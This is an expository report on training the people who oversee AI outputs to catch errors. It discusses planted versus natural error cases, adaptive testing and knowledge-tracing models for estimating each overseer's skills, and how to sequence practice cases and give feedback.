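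Planting an error can leave traces in the text. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test that uses contradictions a language model inserted into papers, and warns that unnatural wording may make them easier to recognise than genuine errors. People who rated 50 of them gave lower ratings for how well the text flowed, though a contradiction may disrupt a passage even when a person writes it. An overseer who learns to notice this disruption would do well in training, but the skill would not help them at work.

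Even errors that look natural may be unrepresentative. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 model-written faulty programs for students' work. They also rated the model's errors more plausible than real students' errors, with average scores of 4.27 and 3.78. The model mostly produced programs with one clean mistake, and faults in conditions or boundaries made up 68% of them. Real students' programs were messier. A clean mistake is useful for teaching a single check, but an overseer who has seen nothing else is poorly prepared for an output with several faults that hide one another.

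Another comparison suggests that planted errors can be much easier to find. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) sorted the errors behind 234 published corrections in the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*, then planted errors of the most common types in other articles by replacing words or numbers. It measured detection with F1, a score from 0% to 100% that is high only if a detector finds most of the wrong words and flags few right ones. GPT-5.4 scored about 52% on the planted errors and 16.9% on the real ones. This evidence is indirect, because the detector was an AI model and people had written the articles. Some of the real errors may also have been impossible to detect without information that only the reporter had. Still, the planted errors closely imitated real types and the gap was large, so a high catch rate on planted errors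 should not be taken as an estimate of performance at work.

The same project shows how the method of planting errors can distort the list of error types. Iwamoto and colleagues left out 30 errors that involved whole phrases because replacing a single word could not reproduce them. They also found that several of the newspaper's typical errors, such as choosing the wrong Japanese characters for a name or writing "two tons" for "20 thousand tons", hardly ever occurred among 620 false answers from two collections of AI errors. Trainers who borrow a list of human mistakes may therefore teach overseers to look for errors that AI systems seldom make.

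A sensible compromise is to introduce each check with planted errors and switch to natural ones once the overseer can do the check. The final test should contain natural errors in any case. No known study has compared the two kinds as practice material for overseers, so this order is a guess based on what each kind is good for.

### How experts make and verify the cases

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how to build such cases. Its five datasets contain sound and flawed solutions to difficult problems, with human-written notes on the flaws. The researchers made them to test AI systems and oversight methods, but trainers could follow the same procedures.

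For each graduate-level science question, GPT-4 drafted two step-by-step solutions. One restated the question writer's correct explanation, and the other argued for a wrong answer. Experts, most with a doctorate in a relevant field, then reviewed both. The flawed solution had to be subtle enough to deceive a non-expert with internet search and a calculator, and it had to contain one step that other experts would agree was the first error. The drafts saved some writing, but the experts changed 165 of the 198 flawed ones and accepted only 33 as they were. Because GPT-4 drafted both solutions, a reader could not tell them apart by noticing that a model had rewritten one of them.

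Programs are easier to verify. GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug into working code, much as contractors have done by hand to train AI critics. The researchers kept an altered program only if it failed its tests. Two programmers judged each program independently, and a university lecturer in computer science decided the 32 cases where they disagreed with each other or with the original label.

The medical dataset uses natural errors, the mistakes GPT-4 made on 319 exam questions. Two clinicians answered each question and assessed the model's reasoning without seeing the answer key. They reported a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither chose the key's answer, and the researchers marked these as unreliable because they couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the key were wrong. A trainer following this procedure for 200 cases would need about 190 hours of clinicians' time and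 might have to discard 30% of the cases. The discarded cases probably include many of the hardest, so the remaining set would be easier than real work.

Reviewers judged every sentence separately for surgery, law and Lojban, an artificial language with strict grammatical rules. In surgery and Lojban, a sentence counted as flawed if both reviewers objected and as ambiguous if only one did. A fifth of the surgical sentences were ambiguous. Trainers should keep ambiguous sentences out of scored tests, because an overseer learns nothing useful from being marked wrong on a point on which surgeons disagree.

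These procedures suggest a minimum standard for reference answers. At least two qualified people should judge each case independently, without seeing the intended answer, and a third should settle disagreements or remove the case. Reviewers should also not be told how many cases are faulty. Partway through the medical work, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model had got only 20% of the questions right. One clinician agreed with the model on 69% of the questions before this announcement and 58% after it. The other clinicians' rates of agreement hardly changed. The questions before and after were different, so the announcement may not have caused the drop, but withholding the figure takes no extra work.

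Each practice case should describe the error as well as record that there is one. On the medical questions, a clinician correctly judged whether the model's solution was sound 58% of the time, but gave a description of the error that matched the reference for only 34% of the flawed solutions. Practice that scores only the flag would reward an overseer who correctly flags an output for the wrong reason. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. Programmers' descriptions of the flaw matched the reference in just 26% of these, though Recchia and his co-authors think some of the flaws were open to interpretation.

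About half of the practice cases should be sound. The science and programming datasets have this balance, which lets trainers estimate d′ about as precisely as possible from a fixed number of cases. It also saves time, because if only one output in a hundred were faulty, as might be true at work, an overseer would have to read 2,000 outputs to practise on 20 errors. Trainers can vary the share of faulty cases between sessions so that nobody learns to flag exactly half.

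The choice of sound cases matters as much as their number. For every citation that doesn't support its claim, the course should include one that looks doubtful but does support it. If all the citations were bad, overseers could get full marks by flagging any answer with a citation. If a model has rewritten the faulty outputs, it should rewrite the sound ones too.

### What happens when the model changes

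A new model can make part of a course obsolete. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five groups that met the threshold for teaching, while the more capable GPT-4o had one, so at most one of five lessons written for the older model would still have qualified. That group covered only 11.2% of GPT-4o's errors. The rest were in groups with lower error ratios, where a warning about the whole group would mostly be a false alarm. Both models are now old. Ashury-Tahan's team also found that versions of a model differ in the errors they make.

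Another reason to retire a lesson is that software can do the check as well as people can, unless the lesson is meant to train people to supervise the software. In the first version of *FindTheFlaws*, every AI model tested was much worse than human experts at finding errors in the Lojban arguments. By the final version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 had matched the experts.

The reference answers in old cases usually remain correct, but how often each error occurs changes. Trainers should therefore draw a new sample of outputs for each new model and recalculate coverage and error ratio. If the model is wrong in 5% of its outputs and a group covers 15% of the errors, trainers must go through about 4,000 outputs to find 30 errors of that type. At the clinicians' pace, this would take one expert more than 1,900 hours. In practice, trainers would have to use software or users'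 complaints to narrow the search, so errors nobody has noticed would stay off the list. Planted errors take much less work to renew, because trainers can apply an old recipe to the new model's outputs and at least keep the style of the cases up to date.

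## Estimating which errors each person can already catch

Once trainers have a list of error types and a stock of cases, they can start finding out which types each overseer misses. A fixed test is a slow way to do this, because many of its cases will be too easy or too hard to reveal much about the person. Education researchers have developed two methods that use answers more efficiently. Adaptive testing chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers and assumes that their ability stays the same during the test. Knowledge tracing updates an estimate of the person's ability after every practice case and allows for learning during practice.

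### Adaptive testing

Most adaptive tests rely on item response theory, which places people and test items on a single scale. In its two-parameter model, a person catches the error in an item with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of catching the error. The slope, a, determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. (Test developers call a the item's "discrimination", but it describes the item, unlike d′, which describes a person.) Trainers can set the scale so that ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among overseers. For citation errors, an item with b = −1 might cite a source about a different subject, while one with b = 1.5 might cite a medical study that found the claimed effect only in patients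 over 70.

Each rater needs a separate ability estimate (θ) for each error type. A rater who is excellent at catching arithmetic errors but poor at citation errors would get a middling score on a single scale, and the trainers would not learn what to teach her.

An answer is most informative when its outcome is hard to predict. The information from one item is

I = a²P(1 − P)

and it peaks at a²/4 when P = 0.5. Information adds up over the items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. No unbiased estimate can do better than this, as Sharpnack, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *BanditCAT and AutoIRT*, note in their description of an adaptive language test at Duolingo.

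The usual rule is therefore to choose the unused item that is most informative at the current estimate. *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory* (2024), which makes a physics test adaptive, applies this rule from the first question by treating a new student as average. Suppose all items have a slope of 1.5 and overseers' abilities follow a normal curve. A new overseer starts with an item of difficulty 0. If she catches the error, her most probable ability is 0.49, so the next item should have a difficulty near 0.49. If she misses the error in that second item, the estimate falls to 0.13.

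The test also needs a stopping rule. The physics version ends after a set number of questions. The test could instead stop once the estimate is precise enough, as *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) does with scales of mental functioning. For a target standard error of 0.3, the total information must reach 1/0.3², or 11.1. An item with a slope of 1.5 that matches the person's ability supplies 0.5625, so about 20 matched items are enough. If every item is two units too easy for her, she catches 95% of the errors, but each item supplies only about 0.10, so the test takes about 109 items.

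The saving comes entirely from avoiding badly matched items. Twenty matched items still leave a standard error of 11 percentage points in her catch rate on errors of that difficulty, the same as any 20 cases with even odds. Measuring five error types this precisely would take 100 faulty outputs and perhaps as many sound ones. At ten minutes each, she would spend about 33 hours on testing before starting any practice.

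Trainers can accept a less precise estimate, because they only have to decide whether an overseer needs a lesson on a given type of error. They can set a standard for each type and stop testing when the 95% range for her ability no longer includes it. If her ability is one unit from the standard, this takes about seven matched items. That figure is optimistic, because it assumes good matches from the start and because checking the range after every answer raises the risk of stopping on a chance result. The test also needs a maximum length, because someone very close to the standard might otherwise never finish.

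Lucky flags make the test longer. A three-parameter model allows for them:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An overseer who flags a fifth of the outputs she can't judge will catch a fifth of their errors by luck, so c is 0.2. Even ideally matched items are then less informative, and the same precision takes 29 items instead of 20. If she flags half of the outputs she can't judge, it takes 55.

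### The cost of an item bank

An adaptive test can match items to people only if the trainers already know each item's difficulty and slope. Estimating these values usually takes hundreds of responses per item, according to Sharpnack and colleagues. If 300 people each judged a bank of 300 faulty outputs, 60 for each of five types, they would make 90,000 judgements. At five minutes per judgement, that would take 7,500 hours, and few organisations have 300 overseers.

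Duolingo's system needs less response data because it predicts an item's parameters partly from its content. A machine learning model first uses features of the item's text to estimate how likely people at each ability level are to answer correctly. The system then fits an item response curve to those estimates. Duolingo used this method to add two new kinds of vocabulary question to its practice test with limited response data. The method may work less well for AI errors. Word difficulty probably depends on features that software can easily measure, such as how common a word is, but how hard it is to notice a false claim depends on what the reader knows and thinks to check.

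Always choosing the most informative item also makes a few items appear far too often. Colleagues discuss the items they see, and an item that everybody has discussed is no longer difficult. Test developers can choose at random among the most informative items, or track how often each one appears and hold back the most frequent. Duolingo instead adds random noise to each item's slope before calculating its information. All of these methods give up some precision to spread use across more items. Each new AI model may also require new items, and many people must try those first too.

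A small team therefore probably can't build a proper adaptive test. It could still have experts sort the cases for each error type into easy, medium and hard, then move an overseer up a level after a catch and down a level after a miss. The result would be less precise, and the experts might misjudge what others find hard, but the team would waste fewer cases on errors that the overseer always or never catches.

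### Knowledge tracing

Item response models usually assume that ability stays the same throughout a test, but practice is supposed to change it. Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed knowledge tracing in the early 1990s for software that taught programming. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* explains that the software divided programming into several hundred rules and estimated the probability that the student had learned each one. The software updated the estimate whenever the student had an opportunity to use the rule. For overseers, each rule would be a check that exposes one type of error.

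The standard version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats mastery of a check as all or nothing. It has four parameters:

- Initial mastery, L: the probability that the person has mastered the check before practice.
- Slip, s: the probability that someone who has mastered it misses the error anyway.
- Guess, g: the probability that someone who has not mastered it flags the faulty output anyway.
- Learning, t: the probability of moving from non-mastery to mastery after a practice case.

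Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, give the equations. The first step is to revise the probability of mastery with Bayes' rule:

after a catch: L′ = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

after a miss: L′ = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)]

The second step allows for learning from the case:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)t

Suppose the initial probability of mastery for the citation check is 0.30, slip and guess are both 0.20, and learning is 0.15. When the overseer catches her first bad citation, Bayes' rule raises her probability of mastery to 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, and the allowance for learning raises it to 0.69. When she misses the next one, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 0.35, and the allowance for learning raises it to 0.45. Her predicted chance of catching the next bad citation is then 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.20, or 47%.

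If she catches the next two, her estimate reaches 0.95, a common threshold for moving a student on to another skill. A trainer might reasonably hesitate to pass someone who has seen only four bad citations and missed one. Even if she missed every case, the estimate would settle at 0.20 and go no lower, because the model includes a 15% chance of learning each time. So a rising estimate is not in itself evidence that the practice works.

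Knowledge tracing models usually also assume that people never forget what they have mastered, according to *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*. This is a poor assumption for a monitor who may wait months for the next real case of an error. Pradhan and colleagues' software includes a version that adds a fifth parameter, the probability of forgetting.

### Factor models and neural networks

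Overseers may get better at a check gradually. Factor models allow for this by using logistic regression to predict the chance of success from the amount of practice. The additive factor model has the form

ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ + β + γT

where θ is the person's general ability, β the easiness of the error type, γ the gain from each practice case and T the number of cases of that type so far. If θ is 0, β is −1 and γ is 0.2, the catch rate rises from 27% at the start to 73% after ten cases. Other versions count past successes and failures separately. They can then distinguish two people who have practised equally but with different results, which this simple form does only through θ.

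The choice of model can affect who gets enough practice. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) show in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* that knowledge tracing can treat groups of learners unequally when the model makes wrong assumptions about how they learn. The common rule of stopping after a fixed number of correct answers in a row has the same problem, while the additive factor model may be fairer. A slower-learning overseer could move on before she has learned a check.

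Neural versions learn patterns across all skills at once, and some predict answers better than Bayesian ones. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (Kostanian and Beklaryan, 2026) compared models on 2017 data from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform. Each model was scored by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well its predictions separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Deep knowledge tracing, a recurrent neural network, scored 0.697, and the Bayesian model scored 0.627. Better Bayesian models can close much of this gap. The extended versions in *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* came within 0.04 of the best models on seven of eight datasets.

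The neural models have two drawbacks for training overseers. They need a lot of data, and they represent a person's knowledge as a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, which makes it hard for a trainer to decide whether to assign practice on citations or arithmetic next.

Language models may help with the shortage of data. *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues Using LLMs* (Scarlatos, Baker and Lan, 2025) estimated what mathematics students knew from their written conversations with tutors. GPT-4o labelled each student reply as correct or incorrect and listed the skills it required. The researchers then trained a smaller language model to estimate mastery of each skill from the conversation so far. It predicted students' answers better than existing methods, especially with little training data. A similar model could estimate overseers' skills from the reasons they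 give for their flags, because those reasons show more about what they checked than the flags do.

Most of these tutoring exchanges involved more than one skill, and averaging a student's mastery probabilities for those skills gave the researchers better predictions than multiplying them. An output with several errors poses a similar problem. If an overseer flags it, trainers can't tell which error she noticed unless she describes it.

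### How reliable are the parameters?

A wrong guess or slip rate will distort every estimate of mastery. Researchers have argued about this problem since 2007, when Joseph Beck and Kai-min Chang pointed out that different parameters can produce the same predictions. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* traces the problem to the model's average learning curve, which is an exponential with three parameters and so cannot determine all four of the model's parameters.

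In the citation example, initial mastery of 0.30 with a guess rate of 0.20 predicts that 38% of overseers will catch the first error and 44% the second. Initial mastery of 0.10 with a guess rate of 0.33 predicts the same percentages, and the two sets of predictions stay identical however long the practice lasts. But after an individual overseer catches one error, her estimated probability of mastery is 0.69 under the first set of parameters and 0.33 under the second.

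*The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) showed that the parameters can nevertheless be determined under mild conditions, because individual answer sequences contain information that the average curve leaves out. In the example, the chance of catching both of the first two errors is 23% under one set of parameters and 19% under the other, so data from enough people will favour one set.

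They identified a different problem, which more data will not solve. If people do not learn the way the model assumes, the best-fitting parameters may contradict their intended meaning. A slip rate of 0.7, for instance, would describe people who have "mastered" a check but usually fail at it. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, warn that the standard fitting algorithm can also stop at a solution that is only locally the best, or produce parameters that make no sense.

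When the model is correct, estimation can work fairly well. Pradhan and colleagues simulated 100 students, each giving about 24 answers on a single skill. The estimates were 0.45 for initial mastery (true value 0.40), 0.05 for learning (0.04), 0.09 for guess (0.10) and 0.04 for slip (0.05). The estimated rate of forgetting was 0.022, about twice the true rate of 0.01. This took about 2,400 answers, so five error types, each treated as a separate skill, would need about 12,000.

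A plausible estimate can mislead if real people don't follow the model. Kostanian and Beklaryan fitted a model with a separate forgetting rate for each topic to the records of 25,000 learners on 39 topics from Junyi, a Taiwanese learning site. The fitted rates mostly reflected how often people got each topic wrong. The rates had a plausible correlation of 0.83 with the topics' difficulty, but it hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the order of each learner's answers, which destroys any information about forgetting. A model with one forgetting rate for all topics also predicted answers just as well.

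The standard Bayesian model had a similar weakness. Its slip rates correlated with difficulty at 0.795 and its guess rates at −0.699. If the same happened with overseers, a high slip rate for citation errors might mean only that the cases in the bank were hard, and trainers could wrongly conclude that people who know how to check a citation are careless about it.

Kostanian and Beklaryan attribute this to how ordinary practice data are generated. Forgetting did occur on Junyi, where accuracy fell from 75% after gaps of less than an hour to 59% after gaps of more than 30 days. But nearly 97% of the gaps were under an hour, so the longer ones had little influence on the fit. They show mathematically that their own model's parameters can be recovered, at least from noise-free observations, if the schedule includes rest periods and periods of single-topic practice. Trainers of overseers control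 the schedule, so they can plan such periods from the start. They would learn more about forgetting from a retest two weeks after the last citation case than from hundreds of extra cases on the same afternoon.

Small teams can't estimate separate parameters for every person. They can instead use a hierarchical model, which combines information across people and draws each person's parameters towards the group average unless that person's answers are good evidence against doing so. Pradhan and colleagues' software also includes this model. It makes the estimates more stable but hides some of the individual differences that adaptive training is meant to use.

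### The overseer who flags everything

Knowledge tracing comes from subjects in which a student cannot get every question right by always giving the same answer, but an overseer can catch every error by flagging every output. If the model is given only such an overseer's verdicts on faulty outputs, with the parameters used above, three cases of each error type on the list will raise her probability of mastering that type to 0.98, and the trainers will conclude that she has nothing left to learn.

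The model must be changed to count verdicts on sound outputs as evidence and to base each person's guess rate on their own false alarm rate. Someone who flags 90% of sound outputs will also flag about 90% of the errors she doesn't recognise.

A simple version of such a model assumes that an overseer who has mastered a check carries it out successfully 75% of the time and then judges the output correctly, whether it is faulty or sound. The rest of the time, she flags outputs at her habitual rate, F. If she has not mastered the check, she always flags at this rate. An F of 0.20 gives the same guess and slip rates as before. The table compares an overseer who has this F with one who has an F of 0.90. Both start with a 0.30 probability of mastery and have a learning rate of 0.15.

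| | Habitual flagging rate 0.20 | Habitual flagging rate 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After flagging a bad citation | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| After a citation that looks doubtful but is sound | 0.76 (she passes it) | 0.28 (she flags it) |

The catch is strong evidence of mastery for the cautious flagger, but almost none for the other person. Most of the rise in her estimate from 0.30 to 0.42 comes from the assumption that people learn from each case. The false alarm then lowers it below 0.30, and it will never reach 0.95 if she keeps flagging both kinds of citation.

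No known study has tested this version on overseers. A person who has mastered a check raises fewer false alarms, so trainers must estimate F either from outputs she cannot judge or together with her mastery. F may also differ between error types, since some people distrust every citation but no arithmetic. It can also change during training, as the misinformation games suggest, so trainers need to keep updating their estimate.

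Evidence from schools supports letting the guess rate vary. Pradhan and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 688 sixth-grade pupils solved problems on the order of arithmetic operations. The experiment varied the colours and spacing of the symbols to match or conflict with the correct order. Conflicting colours lowered the guess rate by 0.08 compared with neutral ones (95% range 0.04 to 0.12) and had no clear effect on the learning rate. If the look of a problem can change how often pupils guess correctly, a guess rate estimated on one oversight interface may be wrong for another.

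Standard software may not allow for overseers who flag most outputs. Pradhan and colleagues cap guess and slip rates at 0.5 to avoid meaningless solutions. This is sensible for mathematics, but it would rule out the correct guess rate for an overseer who flags 90% of all outputs. Trainers who use such software would have to raise the cap and prevent meaningless solutions another way, such as by fitting the sound outputs at the same time.

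### Experiments with annotators

Two projects have applied these models to people doing work that resembles rating. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*, used a learning model to select crowd workers during training. In two experiments, with 27 and 35 volunteers, people answered yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether a flower was a petunia. They first worked on three other subjects, which in one experiment included elephants and planes. They then did three batches of ten practice questions on the target flower. After each batch, they received the correct answers and took a ten-question test.

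The selection algorithm combined each worker's results on the other subjects with a learning curve based on a one-parameter item response model, in which ability grows with the logarithm of the number of practice questions. It removed the weaker half of the workers twice, which left seven in the first experiment and nine in the second. Since every volunteer had completed all the questions, the researchers could apply several selection methods to the same answers:

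| Accuracy of the selected workers | Petunias | Lenten roses |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' method | 79.8% | 96.1% |
| The same method without the learning curve | 78.1% | 95.0% |
| Three simpler methods | 76.4–77.1% | 93.6–95.6% |
| Best possible selection | 91.4% | 100% |

The learning curve may have helped a little, but with so few selected workers the differences could be due to chance. The method also fell well short of the best possible selection for petunias. Across all workers, average accuracy rose from 55% to 79% for petunias and from 65% to 85% for Lenten roses after ten practice questions. These are large gains for a few minutes' work, but no group worked without feedback, so familiarity with the task may explain some of the improvement. The researchers used the model to decide whom to keep, not to choose anyone's practice cases.

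Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha (2022), in *Visual Knowledge Tracing*, tried to predict each person's answers as they learned to classify images. They recruited 150 learners for each of three tasks: telling apart five species of butterfly, distinguishing two eye diseases from healthy retinas, and sorting artificial objects that differed in shape and colour. Each person saw 30 training images with feedback and 15 test images without it, all chosen at random. The researchers trained several models on data from some learners and tested them on others.

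Neural networks that used a learner's earlier answers predicted later ones better than the simpler models did, by about 8% for butterflies and about 6% for retinas. For the artificial objects, where people learned least, a model that assumed no learning did about 3% better. To predict a learner's answer for an image, the successful networks also used that image's correct label, and they did much worse without it. Trainers have these labels for practice images, but they aren't available for real work, so the same networks would predict an overseer's mistakes less well there.

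Data from 150 learners with 45 answers each were enough to detect individual learning on two tasks, which is one encouraging sign for adaptive training. But the tasks were much simpler than oversight. Each image took seconds to judge, and the learner could see all the evidence. An overseer who misses a bad citation may have misread the source or never opened it, and her answer alone does not show which.

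### Good predictions do not guarantee good training

Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that a program could use their model to choose teaching images, but they did not test this. Even if a model predicts answers accurately, training guided by its predictions may not work better. Suppose that half the faulty outputs contain arithmetic errors, which everyone catches 80% of the time, and half contain bad citations, which everyone catches 30% of the time. A model that uses only these two percentages would have an area under the ROC curve of 0.75, higher than the 0.711 that Pradhan and colleagues obtained with the Bayesian model on a large set of ASSISTments data. Yet a program guided by this model would give everyone the same lesson, because the model contains no information about individuals.

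Conversely, a better account of the uncertainty may not improve the predictions. Pradhan and colleagues fitted their model in five ways, from a method that took three seconds to a full statistical analysis that took nearly 14 minutes. All five gave the same score of 0.711. But the slow analysis also showed how uncertain each parameter was, which a trainer could use to decide whether an overseer needs a lesson or just a few more test cases.

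A useful way to test a tracing model is therefore to check whether it correctly identifies each person's weakest error type. Trainers could compare its predictions with results from a longer test that were not given to the model, and see whether the predictions are more accurate than assuming everyone is weakest on the error type the group misses most. If they are not, trainers should give everyone the same course. Even if they are, trainers still need a controlled trial, because practice may not remove a weakness that the model has correctly identified.

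### Estimating skill without reference answers

All these methods need reference answers, which are expensive. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate raters' skill from their verdicts alone. Their method first takes the majority verdict on each output as a provisional answer. It then uses these answers to estimate each rater's catch rate and false alarm rate. Next, it uses those rates to recalculate how likely each output is to be faulty. The last two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

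Raters who are estimated to be more accurate have more influence on the result. Suppose that one output in ten is faulty and that three raters each catch 70% of errors and flag 10% of sound outputs. If two of them flag an output and the third passes it, the odds that it is faulty are 1/9 × 7 × 7 × 1/3, which gives a probability of 64%. Multiplying the raters' contributions is valid only if their mistakes are independent given the true answer.

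The method fails when all raters make the same error. It would have credited all twelve experts who accepted the wrong account of meiosis with a correct verdict. The result is even worse when only one rater catches an error. If nine raters never open the cited sources and a tenth always does, the nine will pass most bad citations and the tenth will flag them. The method will usually treat the majority verdict as correct, count the tenth rater's catches as false alarms and lower her estimated skill. Trainers might then teach their best citation checker to stop flagging bad citations. Adding more raters who don't open the sources would only raise the probability that the method assigns to the wrong answer.

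The method is still useful for finding people whose verdicts are more erratic than their colleagues'. To find out which errors a whole group misses, trainers need at least some reference answers from people who checked the outputs in a different way.

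## Running the practice: which case comes next and what feedback to give

Once trainers know which error types an overseer misses, they must decide what she sees before giving a verdict, which case she gets next, whether to mix error types, how long to wait before repeating an error type, and what to tell her after each verdict. The evidence on these choices comes mainly from mathematics teaching, data labelling and counsellor training, not from studies of overseers.

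### Attempt before help

An overseer should judge each practice case alone before she gets any help. If a hint comes first, her verdict doesn't show what she would have caught at work, and the trainers will overestimate her skill. Early help can also reduce learning. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did better during practice than students who had no AI, but worse on a later exam taken without it. A restricted version that acted as a tutor mostly avoided this harm, but its users learned no more than the students who had no AI.

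However, an overseer who has never learned a check can't attempt it. *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared five ways of training crowdworkers for complex web searches, where workers have to find a good strategy among many possible ones. Expert examples beat the other forms of training on nearly all measures. Checking a source is a similar search, so a session can reasonably begin with one worked example, as long as it isn't a case that the overseer will judge later.

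A short lesson for everybody might serve the same purpose. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school on how chatbots work and fail. Pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, checked the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information. When pupils from the workshop used an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for pupils who had not attended. The workshop pupils' judgments of the chatbot's answers also matched the quality of the prompts more closely.

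Pupils who attended the workshop were not significantly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones than pupils who did not (d′ was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without). The workshop may have taught pupils to act on their doubts more than it taught them which prompts to doubt. Timetables determined which classes attended, so the two groups (116 pupils in total) may also have differed before the workshop.

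### Choosing the next case

The overseer's weaknesses determine which error type she should practise most, but trainers still have to choose among the cases of that type. The cases that best measure her ability in an adaptive test may not be the ones that teach her the most.

Lee, Klie and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-Expert Annotators*, tested whether the order of cases can train people by itself. Forty volunteers read tweets about Covid-19 and chose which of six misconceptions each one expressed. Everyone began with the same ten tweets and then saw another 50 in one of four orders, with ten people per order:

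| Order of the tweets | Average seconds per tweet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.3 | 84.7% |
| Easy to hard, by a language model's estimate | 23.2 | 83.6% |
| Easy to hard, adapted to each person | 26.4 | 83.6% |
| Easy to hard, by difficulty levels the researchers had built in | 21.2 | 85.6% |

Both fixed easy-to-hard orders significantly reduced the time taken, but no order significantly changed accuracy. The personalised order was not significantly faster than a random one. For each volunteer, a model learned from the times taken so far and chose the tweet it predicted they would finish fastest. Its choices barely correlated with the tweets' actual difficulty, probably because a few dozen answers were too little data. A small team would therefore do better to start with a fixed order. Lee and colleagues made a tweet harder by replacing unrelated wrong options with similar ones.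 Trainers could do the same with citations by moving from sources on a different subject to sources that almost support the claim.

Another approach is to choose cases that contradict the overseer's mistaken rules. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, model a learner as someone who switches at random between possible rules in response to feedback. A simplified example shows how this can guide the choice of cases. Imagine that a rater may be using one of two wrong rules:

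- Accept any source that exists. This rule gives the wrong verdict on 40% of citations.
- Accept any source on the right subject. This rule gives the wrong verdict on 20%.

If the trainers think there is a 40% chance that she uses each of these rules, and a 20% chance that she already checks citations correctly, her expected error rate is 0.4 × 40% + 0.4 × 20%, or 24%. A source on the wrong subject would contradict only the rule of accepting any source that exists, which accounts for 16 of the 24 percentage points. A source on the right subject that doesn't support the claim would contradict both rules, so it could remove all 24.

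Singla's team developed STRICT, a greedy algorithm that always picks the example that adds the most next. An example adds less if earlier ones have already taught the same thing. The researchers proved that STRICT is competitive with the best possible teaching policy, and found it effective with simulated workers and on three real image-labelling tasks.

This approach can conflict with ordering cases from easy to hard. A source on the wrong subject is easier to catch, but in the example it teaches less. Trainers also need to know which wrong rules people follow, which they can learn by asking overseers to explain their verdicts. A reasonable compromise is to begin with one easy case, to show the overseer how the check works, and then move quickly to cases that contradict the rules she seems to be using.

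### Mixing and spacing

If every case in a session contains a citation that might be bad, the overseer always knows what to check. She practises checking citations but not deciding when to check them, which may be the harder part, as it was for the scientists in Martin-Boyle's study. After a few cases of the same type, trainers should add outputs with other errors and outputs with none, without saying which are which.

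Asking overseers what they prefer is unlikely to show how much mixing is best. Among the volunteers in Lee's experiment who suggested ordering tweets by topic, some wanted similar ones together to avoid switching between subjects, while others wanted as much variety as possible. Mixing makes it harder for trainers to see how quickly someone is learning a particular check, which is a reason to keep a few short blocks on a single error type.

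Research on memory generally favours spreading practice over several days rather than doing it all at once. Four half-hour sessions over two weeks will probably produce more lasting skill than one two-hour session, but the best interval for overseers is unknown. Trainers can also use the gaps to measure forgetting. Within a session, when an overseer misses an error, they can show her several other cases before another error of the same kind, so that she has to recall the check instead of repeating what she has just read.

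### Feedback after each verdict

Practice without feedback can make people worse. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2026), Louie, Shah and colleagues randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with simulated patients, with or without AI feedback on their replies. Those who received feedback improved by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said. Those who only practised did not improve at either, and their empathy fell by 0.52 standard deviations. Language models scored all these skills.

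Louie's team offers a plausible explanation. The simulated patients reacted sceptically to suggestions, so the counsellors who only practised learned to make fewer unsuitable ones. But the patients responded the same way whether or not a reply was empathetic, and these counsellors gradually paid less attention to empathy. Overseers have a similar problem at work. Usually nothing happens when they pass a faulty output, but colleagues complain about false alarms, so an overseer learning from experience alone would learn mostly from her false alarms.

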